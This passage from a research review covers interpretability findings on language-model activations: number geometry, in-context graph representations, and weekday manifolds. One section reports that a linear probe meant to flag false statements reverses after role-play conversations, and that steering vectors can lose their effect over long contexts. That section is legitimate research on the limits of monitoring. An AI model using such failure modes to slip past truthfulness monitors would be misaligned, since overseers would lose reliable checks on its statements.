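The label changed how much edit distance and numerical distance each mattered, but both mattered under every label. Changing the notation could have a larger effect. For Llama 3.1 70B, numerical distance was a far better predictor than edit distance in base 10 (0.78 against 0.11), but edit distance was slightly better when the prompt presented the numbers in base 4 (0.37 against 0.34).

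These ratings are outputs, so a change in them does not show that the model's internal arrangement of numbers changed. The model could have one fixed arrangement and use it differently when it reads "str".

Marjieh and colleagues therefore also examined activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained two linear probes on the last prompt token, one to predict the numerical distance between the two numbers and the other to predict their edit distance. On pairs from 0 to 500, the numerical probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The edit-distance probe's predictions correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance.

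Numerical distance and edit distance are correlated at roughly 0.3 over this range, because numbers with the same first digit are often close by both measures. The 0.39 is therefore weak evidence that the numerical probe also picked up string similarity, while the 0.53 is better evidence that the edit-distance probe picked up numerical similarity.

The probes show that both kinds of distance are available when the model prepares its rating. But each activation represents a pair of numbers, so the maps the researchers drew from the predictions don't show how single numbers are arranged in activation space. The researchers also used only the prompt without labels, so it is unclear whether "int" and "str" change the activations in the same way as they change the ratings.

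The mixture can cause mistakes. When asked which of two test tubes had a concentration closer to a target, Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube whose concentration had more digits matching the target in 37% of three-digit cases designed to separate the two distances. GPT-4o did so in 0.02%.

### Brackets, tables and numbers in ordinary text

Different ordered quantities can form different kinds of curves. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, compared bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, table position and the size of numbers in web text. In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B, they averaged the activations for each value and ran PCA on the averages.

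For bracket depth and table columns, one component explained more than 90% of the variance among the averages in middle to late layers, and Bassi and Tomar describe these averages as one-dimensional curves. For table rows, reaching 90% took between one and four components, depending on the model. For numbers, which they grouped by order of magnitude (1 to 9, 10 to 99 and so on), it took four or five, and the plots showed no clear order. A linear probe still predicted the order of magnitude, explaining 54% to 69% of the variance on new data at each model's best layer.

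The bracket result is weak evidence for a one-dimensional curve. In Gemma 2 2B, the average for depth 0 was far from the rest, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction. If ten averages were scattered at random around a centre, at a typical distance of 1, and an eleventh were 10 away from that centre, the first principal component would explain about 90% of the variance, even though the ten were in no order.

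The bracket probe also classified over 99% of its training examples correctly but only 53% to 57% of new ones. Bassi and Tomar suggest that it learned to associate particular bracket characters with particular depths. The probe for table columns generalized better, with at least 98% accuracy on new tokens.

The data may partly explain why no curve appeared for numbers. Very large numbers are presumably rarer in web text, so their averages would come from fewer examples, and noise in those averages would look like extra dimensions. A curve can also bend through several dimensions, as the co-occurrence theory predicts for years.

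Numbers are clearly ordered when the sentences around them are controlled. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five short sentences and averaged the activations for each number. In Llama 3 8B, the distances between these averages had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with differences between the numbers' logarithms, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for differences between the numbers themselves. The logarithm also fit better for durations and lengths, which agrees with the logarithmic line that Tiblias and colleagues found for durations.

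Cacioli argues that much of the disagreement over number representations comes from differences in method. For example, a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so a linear probe can do well even when the representations are spaced logarithmically overall.

### Can one probe read every number?

Researchers can test more directly whether different contexts share directions by training a probe in one context and using it in another. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number from the activation at its last token. In their artificial prompts, the task was to pick the larger of two numbers, one in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10².

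In Mistral 7B, a probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation explained over 99.8% of the variance in new examples of the same prompt. A probe trained only on decimals explained 56% of the variance for scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% for decimals. The joint probe shows that at least one direction works for both notations, so the weaker results of the other two probes do not show that the notations use different directions.

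A probe trained on one notation can fail on another even when a single probe would work for both. Suppose decimals have the activation (m, m) and numbers in scientific notation have (m, n), where m is the number's logarithm and n is unrelated to m. On decimals alone, the probe with the smallest weights that recovers m exactly is (½, ½), because both coordinates equal m. On scientific notation, this probe gives (m + n)/2, which accounts for only half of the variance in m if n varies as much as m does. Training on both notations gives the probe (1, 0), which recovers m exactly in each. A probe may therefore fail to transfer because it was trained on too narrow a set of prompts.

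On scientific papers, a newly trained probe explained only 51% of the variance. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces. The training data may also have been too limited, since the probe had 4,000 training examples and about as many weights, and the surrounding text varied far more than in the artificial prompts.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found better transfer with a different probe, which uses sine waves to identify whole numbers from 0 to 999. The probe uses sine waves because language models represent numbers partly through repeating patterns, whose main periods are 2, 5 and 10 according to *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on mathematical prompts,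 but those trained on mathematical prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences. Probes trained on one middle layer also worked well on most other layers, though not on the first and last.

We would expect this asymmetry if number representations have a shared part and a part that varies with the context. A probe trained on varied sentences has to rely on the shared part, while one trained on uniform prompts can use both. The shared part can be small. If it held 15% of the variance in each task and the remaining directions were unrelated, subspace overlap would be about 0.15, which is within the range that Hu, Niu and Varma found. One probe could still read the number in every task.

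Changing the task can leave much of the order of the numbers intact, and at least some directions too. There is weaker evidence that all the distances stay the same, especially for parity and primality. Low overlap also does not establish that each task has its own subspace. A stronger test would fit a rotation from one task to another using eight of the nine numbers, then check whether it places the ninth closer to its actual position in the second task than to its neighbours' positions. The test would also need new sentences for each task, to separate the effect of the task from that of the wording.

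## Can the preceding text rearrange a representation?

In the number experiments, adding a few words before a number changed its activation, though much of the order remained. A longer text can give familiar words relations they never had in the training data, so researchers can test whether the geometry follows the old relations or the new ones.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) built such an experiment, which they called graph tracing, in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). This is not the Park who proposed the causal inner product. They placed common words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid and linked each word to its horizontal and vertical neighbours. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the list of words visited by a random walk along these links. The model had to continue the list with a word linked to the last one, and the list was its only information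 about the grid. When the words were arranged in a ring, the list consisted of random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

For each word, they averaged the activations at its occurrences among the last 50 tokens, then ran PCA on the averages. As the list grew longer, the 16 words formed a recognisable 4 × 4 grid at layer 26, somewhat wider in the middle, where the walk passes more often. In the ring experiment, the representations of "apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

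Existing activations stay the same while this happens, because causal masking prevents later text from affecting them. The activation at the first "apple" is the same however long the list becomes. The model gives later occurrences different activations, which changes the average over the last 50 tokens. Unlike the question in the date experiments, the evidence about the grid comes before most occurrences of each word, so it can affect the activations at the words themselves.

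### Measuring the fit with Dirichlet energy

To measure how well the words fit a graph, Park and colleagues used its Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i and the sum covers all linked pairs. The energy is low when linked words lie close together.

Suppose four words lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and the graph is a ring. If the ring follows the sides, each of its four links has length 1 and the energy is 4. If two links cross, the ring consists of two sides and both diagonals. A diagonal has a squared length of 2, so the energy is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. (The formula that Park and colleagues print counts each link in both directions, which doubles both values.)

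The energy also falls if the arrangement shrinks, and it is 0 if all the words are at one point. Dividing by the sum of the squared distances between all pairs, linked or not, removes the effect of size. That sum is 8 for the square, so the two rings score 0.50 and 0.75, and a ring drawn at random averages 0.67. Park and colleagues repeated their analysis with standardised activations, which cannot all collapse to one point, and got similar but noisier results.

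The energy fell as the list grew. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise steeply, where accuracy is the total probability the model gave to valid next words. Park and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly searches for a low-energy arrangement and then uses that arrangement to answer.

Part of their argument is a theorem about PCA. If an arrangement has the lowest possible energy and its points stay spread out in several directions, its first two principal components are the two slowest waves on the graph. On a ring of n words, a wave with k cycles has an energy of

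2 − 2 cos(2πk/n),

provided its squared values add up to 1. This is 4 minus twice the eigenvalue, 1 + cos(2πk/n), that the same wave had in the toy co-occurrence matrix for months. The slow waves that dominate when neighbours co-occur are therefore the ones with the lowest energy. In Llama, the first two components matched the predicted waves with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 for the ring and the grid, and about 0.75 for a hexagonal grid.

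The match is good evidence that linked words have similar activations, but weaker evidence for a search, because any process that makes linked words similar will favour the same slow waves.

### Two rings of weekdays

The words on the grid had few existing relations that could compete with the new structure. Park and colleagues created a conflict by shuffling the days of the week into a new ring and showing the model random pairs of neighbours from it.

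At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary calendar circle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, so each weekday had a place on both rings. Someone who plotted only one of these pairs would wrongly conclude either that the context had changed nothing or that the new order had replaced the calendar.

The two rings can coexist if, for example, both rings are circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes. Suppose the new ring runs Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday and back to Monday.

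| Pair of days | Distance in the calendar plane | Distance in the new plane |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 1.56 | 0.87 |
| Monday and Thursday | 1.95 | 1.56 |

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance in the full space is the sum of the squared distances in the two planes. Monday is then closer to Wednesday (1.79) than to Tuesday (2.13). Doubling the radius of the calendar ring makes Monday closer to Tuesday (2.61) than to Wednesday (3.25). So a day's nearest neighbours depend on the relative size of the two rings. In Llama, the calendar ring was larger, since PCA ranks components by variance.

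There is a possible confusion in this result. In the co-occurrence theory, the calendar loop also contains faster waves, and the wave with two cycles per week passes through the days in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. If the shuffled ring happened to have that order, it could appear in components 3 and 4 without any context at all. But Park and colleagues also tracked the energy of the new ring and found that it fell in those two components as the context grew, which a pattern present from the start would not explain. (Ordinary text can also shift all the weekdays together, which moves the ring without changing its shape.)

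At first the model continued the list in calendar order, but this soon became much less common, and after enough pairs its answers mostly followed the new order rather than the larger ring. The first principal components therefore need not contain the structure that best matches the model's behaviour.

Park and colleagues also ran an intervention, though they report it only for unrelated words. They changed the last word's activation so that its first two principal coordinates matched the average for another word on the graph. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time, or 77% when they matched three coordinates, compared with 20% without the change. The coordinates therefore affect the answer. But they also help to identify the word, so changing them could make the model treat the last word as a different one without using the ring as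 a whole.

### Copying as a simpler explanation

The model may not need a map of the graph to do this task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) proposes that the model uses a well-known mechanism, the induction circuit, which is a group of attention heads that copies from earlier text. If B came after A earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B the next time A appears. Two consecutive words in a random walk are always linked in the graph, so copying produces valid steps. Ablating the heads in these circuits made the model much worse at the task.

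Park and colleagues had considered copying as an explanation and rejected it. They calculated how accuracy would rise if the model always succeeded once the current word had appeared one or two times before. Neither curve fitted the results for a ring of 50 words or a grid of 25. This rules out perfect copying after one or two examples, but an induction circuit could still explain the results if its influence on the prediction grows gradually with the number of examples.

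Copying could produce the ring as a by-product, too. An induction circuit begins with a head that adds information about the previous token to the current position. Suppose a walk visits ten words on a ring, each word j starts with a vector xⱼ of length 1, and all ten vectors are perpendicular. If the head simply adds the vector of the previous word, which is either neighbour half of the time, the average for word j becomes

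xⱼ + ½(xⱼ₋₁ + xⱼ₊₁).

Before the copying step, every pair of words was 1.41 apart. Now neighbours are 1.00 apart, words two steps apart are 1.58 apart, and all other pairs are 1.73 apart. PCA on the ten averages would show a ring in calendar-like order, with 60% of the variance in the first two components. The ring exists only in the averages, since each activation contains at most the current word and the one before it.

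Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, reproduced the grid in the same model, and its existence is not in dispute. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying alone cannot explain it. They mixed stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When each graph supplied half of the text, PCA showed both graphs, in perpendicular planes. They say that copying would have blended the two graphs into one.

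This argument is weaker than it looks, because principal components are always perpendicular, so finding the two graphs in different components guarantees perpendicular planes. A blend can also contain both graphs. If a copying head adds neighbours from two unrelated graphs, it strengthens the slow waves of each, and both sets can appear among the leading components. In another of the paper's tests, with the ring, the normalised energy rose slightly as the context grew, from 0.785 to 0.828, although a better fit should have lowered it.

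Kowalyshyn and colleagues also patched the activation at the last token from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. In late layers, this shifted the predictions almost completely to the word's neighbours on the grid, even for links that had never occurred in the ring prompt, which they take as evidence against copying. However, the patched activation came from a run where the model had read a long walk on the grid, so an induction circuit could have found those links before the patch.

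### Representations that the model does not use

If the model had built a general map of the grid, it should be able to use the map for other purposes. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* with OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Gemma 3, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

Their first test changed only where the walk appeared. In one condition, it formed the beginning of the model's own reply, so the next word continued that reply. In the other, it was in the user's message, and the model had to start its reply with the next word. The activations matched the graph about equally well in both conditions, but the models reliably gave a valid word when continuing their own reply and struggled when starting a new one.

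An induction circuit could account for this difference, because it looks up the current token. When the model continues a walk, the current token is the last word of the walk. When it starts a reply, the current token is a formatting marker, which has no neighbours on the grid.

In the second test, the walk was followed by up to ten examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The best results were about 40%, on the smaller grid. When Lepori and colleagues instead listed the coordinates of every word in the prompt, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75%. The models could therefore often work out the rule, but not from the walk alone. Longer walks did not help. (Rules that move only one step are a poor test, because picking any word that had been next to the given one in the walk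 would be right about a third of the time on grids and half of the time on lines.)

A possible reason is that the arrangement of the words' activations matched the grid less well when the words appeared again in the examples than it had during the walk. This drop also fits the copying account, because the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid during the walk but not in an example of the two-row rule. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely "inert", meaning that a researcher can detect them but the model does not use them in the new context.

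They also gave the second test to two versions of Gemini 2.5 and two of GPT-5, reasoning models from 2025 that write out intermediate steps before answering. These did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt included the coordinates. Lepori and colleagues had no access to these models' activations, so the failures do not show whether a grid had formed inside them.

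### Which contexts straighten the path of activations

A context can also change the path that the activations take from one token to the next. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how sharply this path turns in Gemma 2 27B. If xₖ is the activation at token k, the step to the next token is

vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ,

and the curvature is the angle between vₖ and vₖ₊₁. It is 0° on a straight line and 120° when the three activations are perpendicular and equally long. Straightening is the average curvature in the first layer minus the average in a later one. The idea behind the measure is that a straighter path may make the next token easier to predict by extending the line.

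In ordinary narrative text, the path became straighter in the middle layers. Shuffling the words greatly reduced this effect. On a grid of 36 words, the path also became straighter as the model read more of the walk. Across five context lengths, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores (logits) the model gave to valid next words. But both increased with context length, and two quantities that rise together over five points usually correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

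Tasks with separate examples gave a different result. When the prompt listed countries with their capitals, the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the path through the answers did not, even though the analysis included only prompts that the model had answered correctly. In riddles, the path through the answers became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a model has several ways to learn from context and that straightening accompanies only some of them. However, answers such as "Riga" are very short, so their curvature is calculated from only a few steps. The researchers also did not test whether changing the path would change the predictions.

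The straightening on the grid may be the same change that Park and colleagues found, measured in a different way. Away from the edges, a random walk returns to the word it just left one time in four. Its average turn is 135° if the words have perpendicular vectors and 90° if they lie on a flat grid. A model that arranges the words as a grid therefore straightens the path through them, whether or not it predicts the next word by extending a line.

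Hosseini and colleagues also ran a better test of copying. They used a hidden grid with 16 positions, each of which stood for four related words, such as four animals. The walk moved between positions, and the model saw one randomly chosen word from each. For some linked positions, they withheld particular pairs of words throughout the context. The model still gave these unseen neighbours higher scores than words from unlinked positions, which it could not have done by copying the pairs. But it could have learned that animals often follow foods, which is copying at the level of categories and does not require a map of the whole grid.

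### A direction for factual answers

Random walks are unlike the text people usually give a model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied a single direction in activation space during more natural conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B.

They wrote yes/no questions on basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with "yes" correct as often as "no". They gave the model each question twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at that word. Using logistic regression, a linear probe for categories, they then found a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. Because the researchers supplied the answers, they could see how the model represented both the right one and the wrong one.

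They summarised the probe's results with a margin score,

margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)],

where φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q and the sum covers all questions. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means that the probe mostly ranks wrong answers above right ones. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out.

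The first test was a short conversation in which the user declares that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples with false answers follow. Before this conversation, the probe, fitted on plain questions, separated new questions cleanly. After the first exchange the separation was much weaker, and after the examples it had reversed. The same happened to a direction for ethical answers, and the effect also appeared in Qwen3 14B.

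The simplest explanation is that the probe had found the answer the model was supposed to give. This is always the factual answer on plain questions, so the two are impossible to tell apart there, but they differ on opposite day. The model followed the user's opposite-day instruction, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on questions from both plain and opposite-day prompts, always labelled by the facts. This rules out any direction that simply reverses with the instruction. They used this stricter probe for the rest of their main analysis.

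### Conversations that reverse the direction

The researchers then replayed longer conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. At several points, they inserted questions about general facts and about the topic of the conversation.

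The margin for general facts stayed positive throughout, but the margin for questions about the topic became negative in both conversations. The model's answers changed in much the same way.

| Questions | Accuracy without a conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99% | 95% |
| General facts, chakra conversation | 99% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
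| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The first topic is a difficult case for a factuality probe because "no" counts as the factual answer to the question of whether the model has subjective experiences, which is disputed. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation because its answers are less ambiguous. The question sets may also be small, since the unrounded percentages for consciousness match 19 and 8 correct answers out of 22. But a few unusual questions are unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

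The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two models, one for and one against machine consciousness, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero.

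The effect was much weaker when the user asked for a science fiction story and the model supplied one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin for questions on that subject. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed it somewhat more, but far less than the conversations had. Mentioning false claims is therefore not enough to reverse the direction, and it matters more that the model's earlier replies assert them.

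The reversal was also clear in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 but not in the 4-billion-parameter version. It was fairly consistent across layers, starting with the first layers where a probe could identify factual answers.

Steering gave less uniform results. The researchers fitted another direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the answer would be "yes". Without a conversation, pushing activations along this direction made the model answer "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often to questions about chakras, but the effect on questions about consciousness did not reverse. The effect of a steering vector can therefore depend on context, and checking that it works at one point in a long conversation does not guarantee that it will work later. Because this direction came from a different token, the test does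 not show whether the factuality direction itself affects answers.

### Changed belief, role-play or a mislabelled probe

The reversal has at least three possible explanations. The model may now treat the claims about chakras as true. It may be playing a character, and the direction may track what that character would say. Or the probe may never have measured factuality, even after the stricter fit.

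Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. The margin followed each speaker in the argument, changed quickly after the self-criticism and changed much less with stories. These results are easier to explain if the model adapts to a role than if it revises its beliefs about the world. The researchers also caution that asking a question may itself affect the role.

The role-play reading and the mislabelled-probe reading are compatible. The table shows three properties that a factual answer could have in each context.

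| Context | Is it true? | Does the prompt call for it? | Would the speaker sincerely hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite day | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chakra conversation | Yes | No | No |

A probe fitted on plain questions could track any of the three. Adding opposite day to the training data rules out the second, but the first and third agree in both contexts and differ only in the chakra conversation. A probe that tracked what the speaker sincerely holds would classify both training contexts correctly and still reverse in the chakra conversation.

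The readings have different consequences for a probe meant to catch false statements. If the model's belief has changed, the direction may still mean the same thing, but the activations for particular claims have moved to the other side of it. The probe would then work as a test of belief, but it would miss any falsehood the model had come to accept. If the model is playing a role, we can interpret the probe's output only if we know who is speaking. If the probe has the wrong label, more varied training data could help.

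A reversal along one direction also does not show that the activations have lost the facts. Another direction might still separate true claims about chakras from false ones, just as a probe trained on two notations could read numbers that a probe trained on one could not. Researchers could test this by training a probe on several role-play conversations, with each claim labelled by whether it is actually true, and then trying it on a conversation about a new topic. If the probe worked, factuality would still be readable despite the role-play. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probes only on general questions, with and without opposite day, so their results don't show whether such a direction exists.

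### Feature dictionaries and the passage of time

Sparse autoencoders raise a related problem, because researchers usually give each vector in the dictionary one label and expect it to hold throughout a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, examined another of their assumptions, which concerns how features at different tokens are related. An autoencoder's training penalises the active features at each token separately and adds up the penalties. If we read a penalty as the negative logarithm of a probability, the sum corresponds to

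P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T)),

where zₜ is the set of feature strengths at token t, R is the penalty and λ is its weight. A product of this kind means that the tokens are independent and that each is equally likely to need many features.

Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe a language model's activations grows along the text. They also found that the 500 preceding activations could account for up to 80% of the variance in the next one. Chance explains some of this, since 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size Gemma 2 2B uses. The rest reflects how much a text repeats and develops the same subjects.

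An autoencoder trained under the independence assumption can still find related features at different tokens, but its training does not encourage it to use the connections between tokens. The assumption can also break a smooth curve into pieces, much as in the experiments of Bhalla and colleagues. This happens when the activations at some point vary in more directions than the autoencoder is allowed features, so it has to switch between different sets of features for nearby points.

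Lubana and colleagues proposed a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts:

activation ≈ predictable part + novel part.

The method splits each activation into a predictable part, which an attention step computes from earlier activations, and a novel part. Only the novel part has to be sparse. On web text, the method's reconstruction error equalled that of the best ordinary autoencoder tested. Its predictable part also followed the slow changes in a text much more closely, with a similarity score of 0.75 compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary autoencoders. In 50 artificial stories, the predictable parts were similar for tokens from the same event and different for tokens from different events.

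This solves only part of the problem with conversations. Both parts use the same dictionary of fixed vectors, so the context can affect how strongly a feature is present but not what its vector means. If a direction separates true from false at the start of a conversation and sincere from insincere at the end, a single label will still be wrong for part of the conversation. Researchers who label a feature from short texts would have to check the label on examples from late in long conversations, including conversations in which the model plays a character.

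## Is the weekday circle continuous or seven separate points?

Researchers measure only seven points, one for each weekday, and draw a ring through them. A position halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent midnight, or uncertainty about which of the two days is meant. It might also represent nothing, if the model never produces activations there.

The difference matters most for steering. If every position on the curve has a meaning, a researcher can move an activation along it and expect a sensible result at each step. The researcher has no such assurance if only seven positions have a meaning, because the rest of the curve was drawn just to connect them.

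### Why seven averages cannot decide

Infinitely many closed curves pass through any seven points. If the seven weekday centroids are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the circle and a straight-sided heptagon both fit them perfectly. Halfway between two days, the circle is 1.00 from the centre and the heptagon is 0.90. More prompts would locate the centroids more precisely, but they wouldn't help us choose between the curves. The co-occurrence theory doesn't help either, because it explains where the names of the days lie without requiring any points between them.

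In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) call the belief that every point along a fitted curve corresponds to a meaningful value of the concept the "continuous manifold assumption". They argue that it needs evidence that the model produces the intermediate activations on ordinary input, and that those activations affect its later processing as an intermediate value would. Bhalla and colleagues relied on the assumption when they steered smoothly from one weekday centroid to another and took the effect on the output as evidence that the model uses the manifold.

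### Early and late on the same day

Engels and colleagues noticed that the weekdays in their plots sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. To find phrases that might fill the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B texts such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They then plotted the layer 30 (of 32) activations at the weekday token in the plane where the plain weekdays form a circle.

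"Very early" moved each day towards the day before it, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. We would expect this if the angle on the circle tracked time continuously, with midnight halfway between two days. But the test was only a plot, with no comparison to phrases unrelated to time, and it did not show that the shifts affected the model's output.

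### Two curves with matching distances

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made a more detailed case for a continuous curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" At the last token of each prompt, they recorded the activation in layer 28 of 32 and the model's probabilities for the next token. They averaged both over all questions with the same correct answer, which gave seven activation centroids and seven average output distributions.

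They then fitted a spline through each set. A spline is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces that join at the given points. The activation curve runs through activation space, and the behaviour curve runs through the space of output distributions, where each point consists of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together.

To measure distances between two output distributions p and q, they used the Hellinger distance,

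d(p, q) = (1/√2) × ‖√p − √q‖,

where √p is the list of the square roots of the probabilities in p. The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For example, certainty about Monday is 0.54 away from an even split between Monday and Tuesday. It is 1 away from certainty about Tuesday, but also 1 away from certainty about Thursday. The outputs form a ring only because the model is not quite certain. When the answer is Friday, some probability goes to Thursday and Saturday, so the distributions for neighbouring days overlap more than those for distant ones.

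For weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues found that distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the behaviour curve. Straight-line distances between activations correlated at 0.89 with the same behaviour distances. The corresponding correlations for months were 0.89 and 0.53. The researchers call the match between the curves an approximate isometry, meaning that distances along one are roughly proportional to distances along the other.

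The match is weak evidence about the arcs between the days. Both curves pass through the days in the same order. If the gaps are about equally long on each curve, distances along both are nearly proportional to the number of days between two points, so their correlation is close to 1. Seven unrelated vectors joined in calendar order would match just as well. Straight-line distances must match less well because they cut across the curve. On a circle, Monday is three times as far from Thursday as from Tuesday along the curve, but only 2.2 times as far in a straight line. The comparison included points between the days, but these came from the two splines, not the model.

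### Sliding an activation along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the curve more directly with steering experiments. They moved the activation from one day's centroid to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and at times unrelated tokens became more probable than any single day. The outputs strayed further from the behaviour curve on the straight paths (0.93 on the researchers' measure) than on the curved ones (0.34).

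They also chose a series of outputs along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would produce them. The search began from a straight line, but the path it found lay closer to the activation curve, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

This is good evidence against steering in a straight line between distant days. On a flat circle, the line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, far from any day's centroid. The result is weaker evidence that the arcs between neighbouring days are meaningful. The curved path goes exactly through the Tuesday and Wednesday centroids, so it would produce those answers in the right order even if the points between centroids had no meaning. The backward search has the same problem, because its target outputs also pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. A heptagon would be a fairer comparison for the curve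 than a single straight line, because it passes through the same seven centroids.

In the experiments, moving an activation from one day towards the next gradually shifts probability between the two days. The model can therefore turn an intermediate activation into an intermediate output, but the experiments do not show that it ever produces such activations itself. Goodfire's plain-language account of its work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, describes the activations as seven clusters in a circle, with a curve fitted to them.

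### Steps at an early layer

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of spline but steered much earlier in the model. They used 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", with each of the seven days. At the weekday token in layer 2, they replaced the activation a with

a + σ(u) − c,

where c is the centroid of the day in the sentence and σ(u) is the point at position u on the fitted ring. This changes the day while keeping whatever is particular to the sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the effect at the final full stop, both in the activation at layer 28 and in the output.

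Moving the activation in equal steps around the ring had little effect near each weekday but a large effect between weekdays, so the total change rose like a staircase. The contrast between the flat and steep parts grew from layer to layer. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly.

Gupta and colleagues did not use arithmetic questions in their main experiment, because if the model had to answer with a weekday, the steps might appear only because it had seven words to choose from. At the end of the sentences they used, the seven names together had only 2% of the probability, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions. Their output measure still relied on those small probabilities, so the staircase in the layer-28 activation is better evidence than the output.

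They also removed all weekday tokens from the output and recalculated the change. The change was much smaller but still had seven peaks between the days. Random sets of other tokens showed a similar, weaker pattern. The weekday names therefore strengthen the pattern but don't fully explain it.

### Sensitivity around the ring

The staircase follows one path, so to map the area around it, Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly the layer-28 activation responds to a tiny change at layer 2. The Jacobian is the table of these responses, with one entry for each pair of input and output coordinates. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures overall sensitivity without favouring any direction.

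Llama's overall sensitivity had seven minima around the ring, one at each weekday. These low areas extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was at points between the weekdays than at the weekdays themselves.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
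| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Gupta and colleagues interpret low sensitivity as a sign that the model is in familiar territory. This idea comes from earlier experiments on activation plateaus. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations A and B from two prompts after the first layer and fed the model mixtures of the form A + α(B − A), with α rising from 0 to 1. When the prompts had different meanings, the output barely changed at first, then changed suddenly, then barely changed again. Untrained models showed no plateaus, and the jumps became sharper with training and model size.

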